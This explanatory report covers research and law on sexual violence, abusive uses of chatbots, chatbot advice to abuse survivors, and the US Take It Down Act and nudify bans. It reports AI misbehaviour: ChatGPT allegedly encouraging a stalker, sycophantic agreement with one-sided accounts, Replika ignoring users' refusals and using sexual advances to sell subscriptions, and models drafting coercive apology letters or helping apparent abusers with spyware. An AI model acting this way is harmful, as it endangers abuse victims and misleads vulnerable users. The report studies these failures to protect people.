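Decades of research on pornography's effect on sexual violence provide the best available test of whether sexual or misogynistic media make men violent, but researchers still disagree about that effect.

Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus (2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries in *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression in General Population Studies*. People who used more pornography were more likely to report sexual aggression, with an average correlation of about 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link appeared in both sexes and in studies that followed people over time. It was stronger for verbal aggression, such as pressuring someone into sex, than for physical force.

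Ferguson and Hartley reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression: Can Meta-Analysis Find a Link?* (2022). They found no association between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression and a weak one for violent pornography, and the better-designed studies tended to show weaker associations. They also point out that sexual aggression tended to be lower in places where pornography became more available. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because policing, reporting and much else changed over the same years.

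The disagreement is partly about which studies to trust and how much to adjust for other causes. A man with a strong sex drive and little regard for women may both watch more pornography and coerce more partners. Controlling for his attitudes removes that distortion, but if pornography helped form those attitudes, controlling for them also removes part of the effect being studied. Experiments would avoid this problem, but it would be unethical to run one with rape as the outcome, so researchers measure substitutes in the laboratory, such as willingness to give a stranger electric shocks.

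The psychologist Neil Malamuth has long argued that averages hide the people most affected. In a survey of American college men, Malamuth, Addison and Koss (2000) found that heavy pornography use was associated with sexual aggression mainly among men already at high risk because of their hostility to women and preference for impersonal sex. This fits the weak average effects and resembles Ford's findings on jokes. It would also make personalised feeds a greater concern than the averages suggest, since a system that learns from watching time will tend to send the most hostile videos to the men who watch them longest.

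## Chatbots used by abusers and by survivors

People tell a chatbot what they want in words, whereas a recommendation algorithm infers it from how long they watch. A man tracking his former girlfriend and a woman who suspects someone is tracking her may ask the same chatbot similar questions, and it can't check who is typing or whether the story is true. Its answers are usually private, unlike Grok's replies on X.

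### What abusers use chatbots for

Coercive control is a pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that wears down a partner's freedom. Much of it takes place in messages. A man may present tracking as care or blame his partner for his anger, and a chatbot can write such messages for him. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) found that four of six widely used chatbots refused fewer than 1% of requests to justify digital abuse of a woman, while the other two refused 91% and 97%. All six refused nearly every time when the researchers put a notice about European law before such requests.

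Abusers found excuses long before chatbots existed, and nobody appears to have measured whether a ready supply leads to more abuse.

Impersonation also predates chatbots. A man may take over his former partner's account and post as her to ruin her reputation. A chatbot could help him imitate the way she writes, but there are no good figures on how often this happens.

### The Pittsburgh stalking case

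The best-documented case of a stalker using a chatbot is that of Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old podcaster from Whitehall, near Pittsburgh. In December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted him on 14 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats against 11 women in five states. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), he turned up at women's homes and workplaces, tried to get them fired, posted their pictures, names and locations without their consent, and threatened to break their jaws and fingers. Two of the women obtained protection orders, which he violated.

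Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* quotes an indictment alleging that Dadig relied on ChatGPT's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms. He called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", and said it had told him to keep messaging women and to go where the "wife type" gathers, such as athletic communities. It also allegedly encouraged him to continue his podcast because "haters" meant money, and assured him that "people are literally organizing around your name".

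Most of these quotations come from Dadig's account, on his podcast, of what ChatGPT told him. He had reason to exaggerate because he was presenting himself to an audience as a man with a mission. The chat logs would help in judging the advice because they would show what he had told ChatGPT beforehand. Suggesting a gym to a lonely man who likes exercise is ordinary dating advice, but it is reckless if he has just said that several gyms have banned him for harassing women.

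Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty* again mentions the chatbot's advice. According to TribLive, his lawyer told the court that he had been severely mentally ill at the time, had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and had been in hospital three times that autumn. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him in October to nearly four years in prison and called his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable".

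He was convicted of stalking the women, but no court had to decide whether ChatGPT made him worse. Court Watch dates his first gym bans to the summer of 2024, a year before the period prosecutors described. If that date is right, the harassment began well before most of the conduct in the charges. Constant encouragement plausibly helped keep a sick and angry man going, but how much difference it made can't be determined from the public record.

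*Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) reports that a former financial analyst in Florida used ChatGPT to plan the kidnapping, sexual assault and murder of his former girlfriend, and that OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, alerted the FBI. He received eight years' probation. A company can recognise an explicit plan for murder, but the questions Dadig described, about where to meet a wife and whether to keep podcasting, would look harmless to most reviewers.

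### Agreeing with a one-sided account

Dadig's account fits a known weakness called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust models to produce more of the replies that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance.

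Sycophancy is a particular problem in relationship disputes because the chatbot has only one person's version. Suppose a man writes that his girlfriend "disrespected" him by going out without telling him. A friend might know that he checks her phone every night, but he left that out of his message. If the chatbot replies that he deserves honesty and has every right to feel hurt, he may take this as an impartial judgment and even show it to her.

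*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments that tested part of this. Some participants considered a hypothetical chat about a conflict with another person, and others chatted live with a model. Those who got an agreeable model were less willing to repair the conflict than those who got a less agreeable one, by 28% in the hypothetical version and 10% in the live one. An exploratory analysis suggested this could be because the agreeable model less often encouraged people to consider the other side.

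A later test with 1,099 people did not support that explanation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that a single conversation with an agreeable model neither increased blame of the other person nor reduced perspective-taking, compared with a neutral model. The two results are compatible, because someone can feel less inclined to apologise without blaming the other person more. But together they suggest that one chat has a modest effect, and the live figure of 10% is probably a better guide than the 28%.

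Both studies concern everyday conflict, and it isn't clear how far they apply to abuse. Willingness to repair a relationship is usually a good sign after friends quarrel, but it is a warning sign in a man whose former partner has a protection order against him, because his attempts at repair are a form of stalking. Being less ready to apologise might be an improvement for a woman whose partner blames her for everything. An experiment on abuse would need to measure different outcomes, such as whether a man thinks he is entitled to contact a woman who has told him to stop.

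### Companion chatbots that ignored refusals

Companion chatbots are designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. One of the best known, Replika, had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 reviews of Replika from Google's app store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and used software to select the 35,105 negative ones. A language model then flagged 1,040 as complaints of sexual harassment, and human readers confirmed 800.

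In 177 of the 800 reviews (22%), users said the chatbot persisted after they objected, sometimes after a plain "no" or "stop". Another 106 complained that the chatbot sent photos uninvited or asked for them. In 85, a safety feature had failed. Some of these users had chosen "friend" or "brother" as the type of relationship and still received sexual advances. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

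The complaints peaked at 2.97% of reviews in one month. The paper dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end in October 2023, so the peak was probably in December 2022, when Replika extended erotic selfies to its male characters. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023, following action by Italy's data-protection authority. These figures don't measure the share of users who had such an experience, because most people never write a review and the researchers could not see the conversations. The language model may also have missed some complaints.

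In 93 of the reviews, users described romantic or sexual advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription, and some said the chatbot sent a blurred intimate picture that they had to pay to see. If those accounts are accurate, the advances served as advertising, and users who had asked for a friend had not agreed to them. Some people will resist calling the chatbot's behaviour harassment because it has no desires, but the company's choices are easier to judge.

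### Does a partner who never refuses teach disregard for consent?

Another worry is that a man who spends months with a companion chatbot that always does what he wants may get used to having his wishes met at once, and then come to see a real woman's reluctance as a fault or an obstacle. Kant similarly argued that a man who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with people.

Teaching companion chatbots to refuse may not solve the problem. In *Robots, Rape, and Representation* (2017), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a sex robot able to refuse would let its owner act out a rape, while one unable to refuse might represent women as always available. With chatbots, a user can also often reword a request until the chatbot stops refusing. This may teach a man to keep trying after a "no", which may be a worse lesson than he would learn from a companion that always agreed.

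The closest evidence for the argument comes from research on agreeable chatbots, which found that people came to find contact with other humans more effortful and less satisfying over time. People who used a neutral chatbot felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on the study's scale. The gap was only 0.13 points among people who used the agreeable chatbot. An agreeable chatbot can therefore change what people expect from others, though the study measured how understood people felt and did not examine sex.

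One objection to this argument is that users know software has no wishes to override, and most people can keep fantasy separate from their conduct. The Replika reviews give this some support. Many reviewers were disgusted when the chatbot ignored their refusals, so they were applying ordinary ideas about consent even to a machine. But they were defending their own boundaries, which is easier than respecting someone else's, and men who enjoyed overriding a companion's refusals had no reason to complain in a review.

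Namvarpour and colleagues note that little research exists on users' mistreatment of AI. If companion chatbots affect users as pornography does, the danger will come mainly from men who are already hostile to women. That seems most likely, but it is a guess based on another medium. A company could test it by giving consenting adult users different versions of a companion for several months, then asking how they would respond to a hesitant human partner.

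### How well chatbots answer survivors

Many people now take personal troubles to chatbots. In a 2025 poll for the charity Mental Health UK, cited in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), around one in three of 2,000 British adults had turned to AI for help with their mental health. Survivors of technology-facilitated abuse have another reason to use chatbots, because expert help is scarce. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) identifies only three clinics in the United States that specialise in this kind of abuse.

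Researchers gathered questions from interviews with survivors and from Reddit and Quora, such as how to find tracking software that a former husband had installed. They put these questions to two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to two chatbots built for survivors of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. They told the general models to put the survivor's safety first, which gave them an advantage they would not have in an ordinary conversation. Two researchers rated 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, using guidance from organisations that support survivors.

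They judged 86% of the answers imperfect in at least one respect. This standard was strict, since a single omission was enough, and most of the answers were at least partly complete. The safety ratings are more worrying. Even GPT-4o, which did best, had 54% of its answers rated unsafe, mostly because they left out a necessary warning. Aimee did worst, with 74% rated unsafe.

The chatbots most often left out a warning not to alert the abuser before collecting evidence, which was missing from 88 answers. Another 80 answers failed to mention that changing a password or removing an app could lead him to escalate. Some of the technical advice was wrong. The chatbots recommended a VPN 21 times for spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment, but a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, stops none of these. They also suggested jamming or faking a GPS signal five times, and jamming is illegal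 in the United States.

The accuracy ratings are less certain than the safety ratings. The two raters first scored the same 30 answers to check that they agreed, and both rated every answer completely accurate. They later found inaccuracies in 44% of GPT-4o's answers and 62% of Ruth's. At those rates, 30 accurate answers in a row would be extremely unlikely, so either the first batch was unusually easy or the raters became stricter. The raters also agreed well on safety, and for that measure the batch included both good and bad answers.

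Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 survivors how confident they would feel about following the advice. Most felt at least somewhat confident, and they were no more confident about answers that the experts had rated perfect. Only 22 answers received that rating, so the study could have missed a real difference. Still, a survivor who follows bad advice because it reads well may not learn that it is bad until her partner reacts. Many participants saw that danger. One wrote that getting her own phone plan could lead to an argument about why she wanted it.

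The researchers also kept questions that seemed to come from abusers, such as one asking which spyware works on a recent iPhone. All four chatbots gave some help with these, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of them. A chatbot built for survivors may be easier to misuse if its makers assume that all its users are survivors.

### Asking for help with an apology

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now old, and newer models do better in at least one situation. For *Same violence, different answer*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested seven models in June and July 2026 with a message from a fictional woman. Her boyfriend wants to see her location at all times, and she refused because she wanted some space. He was upset, so she asks for help writing a letter that apologises, promises to share her location and says it is all her fault.

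The researchers sent each model eight versions of this message in nine languages, repeating each one seven times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each declined to write such a letter all 504 times. The other five models wrote one in 30% of their English replies, 64% of their Hindi replies and 80% of their Chinese replies. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, declined in 84% of its English replies but in only 2% of its Chinese ones.

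Many replies gave good advice and then undermined it. One from Gemini 3.5 Flash called the boyfriend's argument manipulation, then wrote a letter in which the woman agreed to turn on location sharing. The boyfriend would see only the letter, so he would have her written agreement to something she had first refused and then accepted only under pressure.

The boyfriend's excuse also affected how often the five models declined. They declined 67% of the time when he said he wanted to keep her safe, and 45% of the time when he spoke only of love or said that a former girlfriend had cheated on him. They declined 56% of the time when he was so distressed that he couldn't eat or sleep, and 48% otherwise. This suggests that sycophancy wasn't the main cause of the failures, since the woman was more anxious to placate him when he was very distressed, and one would expect sycophantic models to give in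 more often then.

Arguably, not every such letter should count as a failure. A woman may know that her partner will be violent tonight unless she placates him, and if a chatbot declines, she has to write the letter alone. Lyu and colleagues answer that an experienced advocate would help her think the request through and leave the decision to her. That is a good standard, but a single reply can't show whether a chatbot would meet it, because an advocate would first ask whether she was in danger. The test also used the models without the extra instructions that companies add to their consumer apps, so people using those apps may get different answers.

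### Services built for survivors

The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth, a chatbot that runs on a Claude model. In tests by Prakash and colleagues, Ruth did no better than the general chatbots, and survivors found its advice the hardest to follow. Its answers open with a standard preamble and can be very long. One reply to a person who asked for urgent help with a spying spouse was 692 words long. A hotline's recommendation is likely to make people trust a chatbot more, so hotlines should base their recommendations on tests of the chatbot's answers.

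Sophia, a chatbot from the Swiss nonprofit Spring ACT, explains survivors' options and lets them store evidence somewhere other than their own phone. This matters because a partner who finds screenshots of his threats may delete them or become violent. Nobody knows whether Sophia makes survivors safer, because usage counts can't show that and no published trial appears to have compared its users with similar people who didn't use it.

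Lyu and colleagues cite a review of 36 chatbots that address domestic violence, 16 of which had no privacy policy. A survivor who uses one of those 16 cannot find out who can read what she writes or how long the company will keep it.

### When the abuser can read the conversation

When a survivor uses a chatbot, the most immediate danger is usually that her partner at home will read the conversations. Chatbots commonly save past conversations to the user's account, so a partner who knows the password can read them from his own device. Spyware can show him the screen as she types. Encryption doesn't help if he can unlock her phone, a point Prakash and colleagues make about secure messaging apps. Deleting the history protects her only if he hasn't already read it, and a suddenly empty history may make him suspicious.

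It is safer for her to use a device he has never touched, such as a computer in a public library or a phone borrowed from a specialist clinic. A phone he has lent her is not safe, because he may have left tracking switched on. Securing all her accounts at once is also risky, because he may notice that he has lost access. It is better to first plan how she will stay safe if he notices, and to save any evidence he might delete.

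Survivors most need a human adviser for that planning. Prakash and colleagues advise survivors to follow a chatbot's suggestions only if they feel safe and already have a safety plan. Anyone who faces death threats, strangulation or a weapon, or who is preparing to leave a violent partner, needs the emergency services or a specialist advocate. Judging who is in serious danger is difficult even with the risk tools that police and hospitals use, and a general chatbot isn't designed for it. An adviser can also examine a woman's phone, go with her to court and call the next day to check that she is all right.

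Lyu and colleagues cite Australian services for migrant and refugee women, which report that qualified interpreters are often unavailable and that an abusive partner who interprets can control what the police or a doctor hears. A chatbot that works in the woman's own language would let her describe her situation without him. However, most of the models in the apology test gave in more often in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese than in English, so she might get worse advice than an English speaker would.

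## The US Take It Down Act and removal on request

A woman who finds a sexual image of herself online usually wants it removed before anything else, and often only the platform can delete it. Until May 2026, no US federal law required platforms to remove such images at an adult victim's request, although copyright owners had had a federal takedown process for decades.

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers led by Qiwei Li at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed every image reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after more than three weeks.

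The audit covered one platform, and with only 25 images reported as non-consensual nudity, X might really remove up to about one in nine such images and still have removed none here. But the gap between copyright and nudity reports is far too large to be luck, and there is an obvious legal reason for it. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from lawsuits over the material. Ignoring a nudity report carried no comparable risk. Few victims can rely on copyright, though, because it normally belongs to whoever took the picture. Copyright helps someone whose selfie was stolen but not someone whose boyfriend shot the footage, and it is less clear who owns a fake made from a holiday photo.

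For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 American adults who had survived intimate image abuse. As the title suggests, the platform hosts the abuse, controls the evidence and decides whether the picture comes down. A survivor may need to save the picture, its web address and the account name before she requests removal, because afterwards she may have nothing to show the police. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how often survivors lose evidence this way, but any survivor who wants both removal and a prosecution faces this risk.

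### What the Act makes a crime

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove such images within a set time after a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, although every state already had some protection against such images, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025). President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The criminal part applied immediately, and platforms had a year to prepare for the removal requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

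The crime is to publish an image knowingly through an online service. What else prosecutors must prove depends on whether the image is real and whether it shows an adult:

| | Real image of an adult | Fake image of an adult | Real or fake image of a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent or privacy | The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy | The person did not consent to publication | No condition |
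| Other conditions | The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in public or commercially; it is not a matter of public concern; publication caused harm or was meant to | The same | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse anyone |
| Longest sentence for publishing | 2 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Longest sentence for threatening to publish | 2 years | 18 months | 3 years if real, 30 months if fake |

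The Act defines consent as "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation and coercion. Agreeing to have a picture made, or sending it to one person, does not count as consent to its publication. Congress did not mention withdrawal of consent. Someone who agreed to publication and later regrets it seems to have no claim under the Act, because a claim depends on whether the image "was published without the consent" of the person it shows.

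The Act counts a fake as a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic image, whatever tool was used to make it. It treats a photorealistic nude retouched by hand the same as one from a nudify app. A cartoon or a fake with visible seams falls outside the definition, however much it humiliates the woman it depicts.

The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law, under which the image must show exposed genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. Most of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January 2026 would probably not qualify. The Act also doesn't cover people who make a fake and keep it, or people who only offer the tool. Laws in Minnesota and the European Union do cover the tools.

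### What a valid request contains

A removal request must be in writing and include a physical or electronic signature, enough information for the platform to find the image, contact details, and a brief statement, with any relevant details, that the person depicted believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. She can authorise somebody else to send the request. The Act doesn't require her to prove her identity or show that the image has harmed her. But she has to know where the image is, and a schoolgirl whose classmates are sharing it in a closed chat group often doesn't.

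The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies". A cropped or mirrored version isn't identical, so the duty doesn't cover it, and the Act doesn't require platforms to check future uploads. The National Law Review reports that officials advise platforms to do so anyway, using hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints of images.

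The removal duty is wider than the crime in one respect, because it applies regardless of harm, public concern or earlier exposure. If someone copies a performer's paid video to a free site, she can plausibly demand its removal because she never agreed to its publication there. But a prosecutor might be unable to charge the person who copied it, because the performer had exposed herself commercially.

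The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly offer a forum for users' content, and to any that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Broadband providers, email services and sites that mostly choose their own content, such as a newspaper with a comments section, are exempt. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, advises in its *Reminder* that any platform with user uploads should assume the duty applies.

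The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the Act's removal requirement and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. The Act does not give victims the right to sue a platform that ignores their requests. They can complain to the FTC, which decides whether to act.

### False requests and encrypted messages

Free-speech objections to the removal duty start with the platform's incentives. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an image up after a valid request, but the Act protects it from any claim over the removal of a lawful image if it acted in good faith because publication looked unlawful. A cautious platform will therefore delete the reported image, since it has only 48 hours to decide and no reliable way to check consent.

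A vindictive man could pose as his former partner, who sells videos of herself, and ask a platform to delete them. The Act sets no penalty for a knowingly false request and gives the person who posted an image no right to contest its removal. Under copyright law, by contrast, someone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement can owe damages, and the uploader can send a counter-notice to have the material restored.

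Supporters of the Act have a good argument for fast removal, since a platform can restore a picture it deleted by mistake but can't recall the copies that strangers saved while it was deciding. They can also point out that the duty covers only nude and sexual images, so nobody can properly use it against a critical article. But neither argument justifies the missing right of appeal, because an appeal after removal would not delay the removal. A penalty for false requests is harder to design, because real victims can seldom prove that they did not consent, and the threat of punishment might frighten them off. A penalty limited to people who knew they were lying, as in copyright law, seems a reasonable compromise.

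News is a harder case because Congress exempted matters of public concern from the crime but not from the removal duty. If a newspaper posts a picture on social media of guards humiliating naked prisoners, a prisoner in the picture could demand its removal, and arguably he should be able to. But a stranger pretending to be him could send the same request, and the platform would have little reason to investigate.

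The other main objection concerns private messages. The Act exempts email by name but not messaging services, and it includes "messages" in the user content that a covered forum may carry. The FTC's guidance lists messaging among the services that the law may cover, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipients can read a message, so the company can't look for copies unless it weakens the encryption or scans pictures on users' phones. Either measure would also expose survivors who use such services to plan an escape.

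The Act's wording gives encrypted messaging services some protection. It covers only services that serve the public and "primarily" provide a forum, which arguably excludes one-to-one chats. It also requires only reasonable efforts to find known copies, and a company can hardly know about a copy it cannot read. This reading is plausible, but a company that relies on it risks the FTC and the courts interpreting the Act differently. Congress could settle the matter by exempting end-to-end encrypted messages. Such an exemption would not have to protect groups like the Korean "humiliation rooms", because Telegram's group chats don't use that kind of encryption.

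### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, about a week before the removal duty began. On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026) started enforcing the duty and opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act on valid requests or give people no way to make them.

For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, journalists reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. Such a review can show whether victims are able to request removal. Finding out whether platforms then act within 48 hours would require repeating the Michigan audit with the new forms.

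On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. According to the FTC's template for these letters, staff had reason to believe that each company was covered by the Act, and they had identified potential violations, including the lack of any way to request removal. The letters were not formal findings. The FTC asked each company to get in touch within 48 hours to discuss how it would comply.

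This is an odd way to act against nudify tools, because a company could add a request form, satisfy the complaint and carry on selling fake nudes. The form would help a woman whose picture appears in a gallery on the site, but many of these tools only give the file to the customer, so the woman pictured has nothing on the site to report. The letters may still be useful if they help the FTC identify the tools' hidden owners.

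By early December 2026 the FTC did not appear to have announced a case against any platform for failing to remove an image. In September it published guidance for the public on how to complain, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In October it sued a firm that sold help to victims of sextortion, alleging that the firm misled them into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. Although this is a deception case, it suggests that when platforms and police are slow to help, or don't help at all, some victims will pay others who promise more.

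Prosecutors have used the criminal part more. James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, probably the first person convicted under the Act, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He had harassed his victims by phone, text and online posts, and had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years. The Act allows at most two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for one of a child, so the other crimes must account for most of that sentence. Such prosecutions are becoming more difficult, according to experts cited in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is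 trying to combat abusive AI* (2026).

Two New York cases depend more directly on the Act. Prosecutors allege that Cornelius Shannon, 51, posted at least 360 albums of fakes showing about 90 women, and that Arturo Hernandez, 20, posted about 113 albums showing about 50, some of them private individuals. The US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* counts albums posted from 19 May 2025, the day the Act became law, so if the charges are true, the Act did not deter either man. Each faces up to two years in prison.

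In June 2026 American authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police had alerted the American authorities to the website, and they shared evidence with France, where police arrested someone in Nice. The arrest may matter more than the seizure, since a site can reopen at another address.

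NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the Act, says emphatically in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that the Act is being enforced. Its first example is the domain seizures, which are good evidence about the criminal part but don't show whether a platform responds to an ordinary woman's request.

### What happened after MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes grew out of Reddit's 2018 ban on its deepfakes forum, opening a week later. The site closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House passed the Act, and blamed a "critical service provider" that had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the closure.

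*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines whether the two events reduced the posting of sexual deepfakes elsewhere. It counts posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on three sites: 4chan's board for adult requests and two pornographic sites it calls Website A and Website B. Website A has a subforum for deepfakes, and Website B sorts its pictures by tags such as "AI-generated" and "Fakes".

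A whole site may become busier for unrelated reasons, so the researchers needed more than a comparison of posts before and after April. They used a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without the two events. To build it, they weighted subforums for other kinds of pornography on the same site so that their combined activity best matched that of the deepfake section before the vote. They then tracked the same weighted mixture after the vote. If it predicts 1,000 posts in a week in June and users make 1,700, the estimated effect for that week is 700 extra posts.

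To check whether such a gap could easily arise by chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other subforums, as if the Act had targeted it. If the Act had a real effect, the deepfake subforum's gap should stand out from the rest.

| Section | Average difference in posts per week | Average difference in newly active contributors per week | Rank of the change in posts |
|---|---|---|---|
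| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Users are anonymous | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | No reliable estimate | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | No reliable estimate | 8th of 48 |

The 4chan increase is about a third of the board's average weekly posts. In a sample of 1,000 posts that opened threads there, 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes, often of girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved the activity to other sites without suppressing it.

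The data are evidence against any large, immediate deterrent effect on these three sites, but they are much weaker evidence that the events caused the increase. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the Act or reacted to a British deadline for online safety rules. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so some of its later surge may have been pent-up demand. Ranking first of ten was the strongest possible result in the 4chan test, and it would happen by chance one time in ten.

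A more serious problem is that AI tools kept improving in 2025. Subforums for ordinary pornography would not capture that trend, so the method could attribute growth from better software to the law. Website B gives some reason to suspect this. Posts tagged "AI-generated", which can include pictures of invented people, rose sharply. Posts tagged "Fakes", meaning pictures altered to look like someone else, did not change significantly, although users may have changed which tags they used.

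The increase also seems too large for displacement to explain all of it. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, an average of about 134 a week. The increase on Website A alone was more than five times that average. MrDeepFakes was probably busier than average near the end, but its former users would still have had to post far more often after moving to account for the whole rise. The researchers did not track individual users between sites, and they counted users as newly active if they had not posted for two months.

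The study can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure, because they came a week apart. It also can't test the removal duty, because its data end on 30 September 2025, nearly eight months before the duty began. It found no sign that the three sites were taking images down, but the Act did not yet require them to. A test of the duty would need data from after May 2026 and should include ordinary platforms such as Instagram and X. A victim's colleagues and relatives are more likely to see a fake there than on a deepfake forum, so prompt removal could spare her a great deal of harm even if the forums stayed as busy as before.

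## Banning the tools: Minnesota and the European Union

A woman can ask a platform to remove a fake image of herself only after somebody has made it and she has found it. In 2026 Minnesota and the European Union tried to act earlier by banning the software that makes such images. Minnesota's ban took effect on 1 August, but a federal appeals court suspended it two months later. The EU's ban took effect on 2 December.

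### What Minnesota prohibits

Before voting on the bill, Minnesota legislators heard from three women whose photos the same man had used to make sexual images. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, testified that he was a friend she had trusted for over 20 years, and that he made sexual images and videos of her using a family photo taken from her private Facebook account. He did the same to more than 80 other women, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The House passed the bill by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0, according to the office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026).

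The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from "nudifying" pictures for users or letting users do it themselves. A picture counts as nudified if it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the unaltered original did not show, and if it looks real enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to that individual. The law also forbids advertising such a service.

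The law defines intimate parts broadly, as the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The state's lawyers accept that the ban applies if software alters a photo of a fully dressed man to show him in a Speedo. The ban would therefore probably cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January 2026, most of which fall outside the federal Take It Down Act.

Services that require the user's own "technical skill" are exempt. The user must apply substantial skill to shape the result, so a program for painting a fake by hand over several hours is lawful. It is less clear how the exemption applies to the many photo editors that offer both manual tools and a one-click AI function.

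The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a service that fulfilled a thousand requests could in theory owe $500 million. Its customers would owe nothing under this law. The woman in the picture can also sue the service for up to three times her losses, including mental anguish, and for punitive damages. The state's penalties would fund grants to organisations that support crime victims.

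The law makes no exception for consent, so an operator who nudifies a woman's photo at her own request still breaks the law. There is also no exception for an operator who didn't know what a user was doing or who tried to prevent it. These omissions make the law simpler to enforce, but they have also made it easier to attack in court.

### xAI's free-speech argument

xAI, the maker of Grok, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including pictures, from most government restrictions. xAI's argument runs roughly as follows:

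1. The pictures people make with Grok are speech, and xAI may defend that speech in court.
2. The law restricts these pictures because of what they show, so judges must apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test.
3. The law covers a great deal of harmless and valuable speech.
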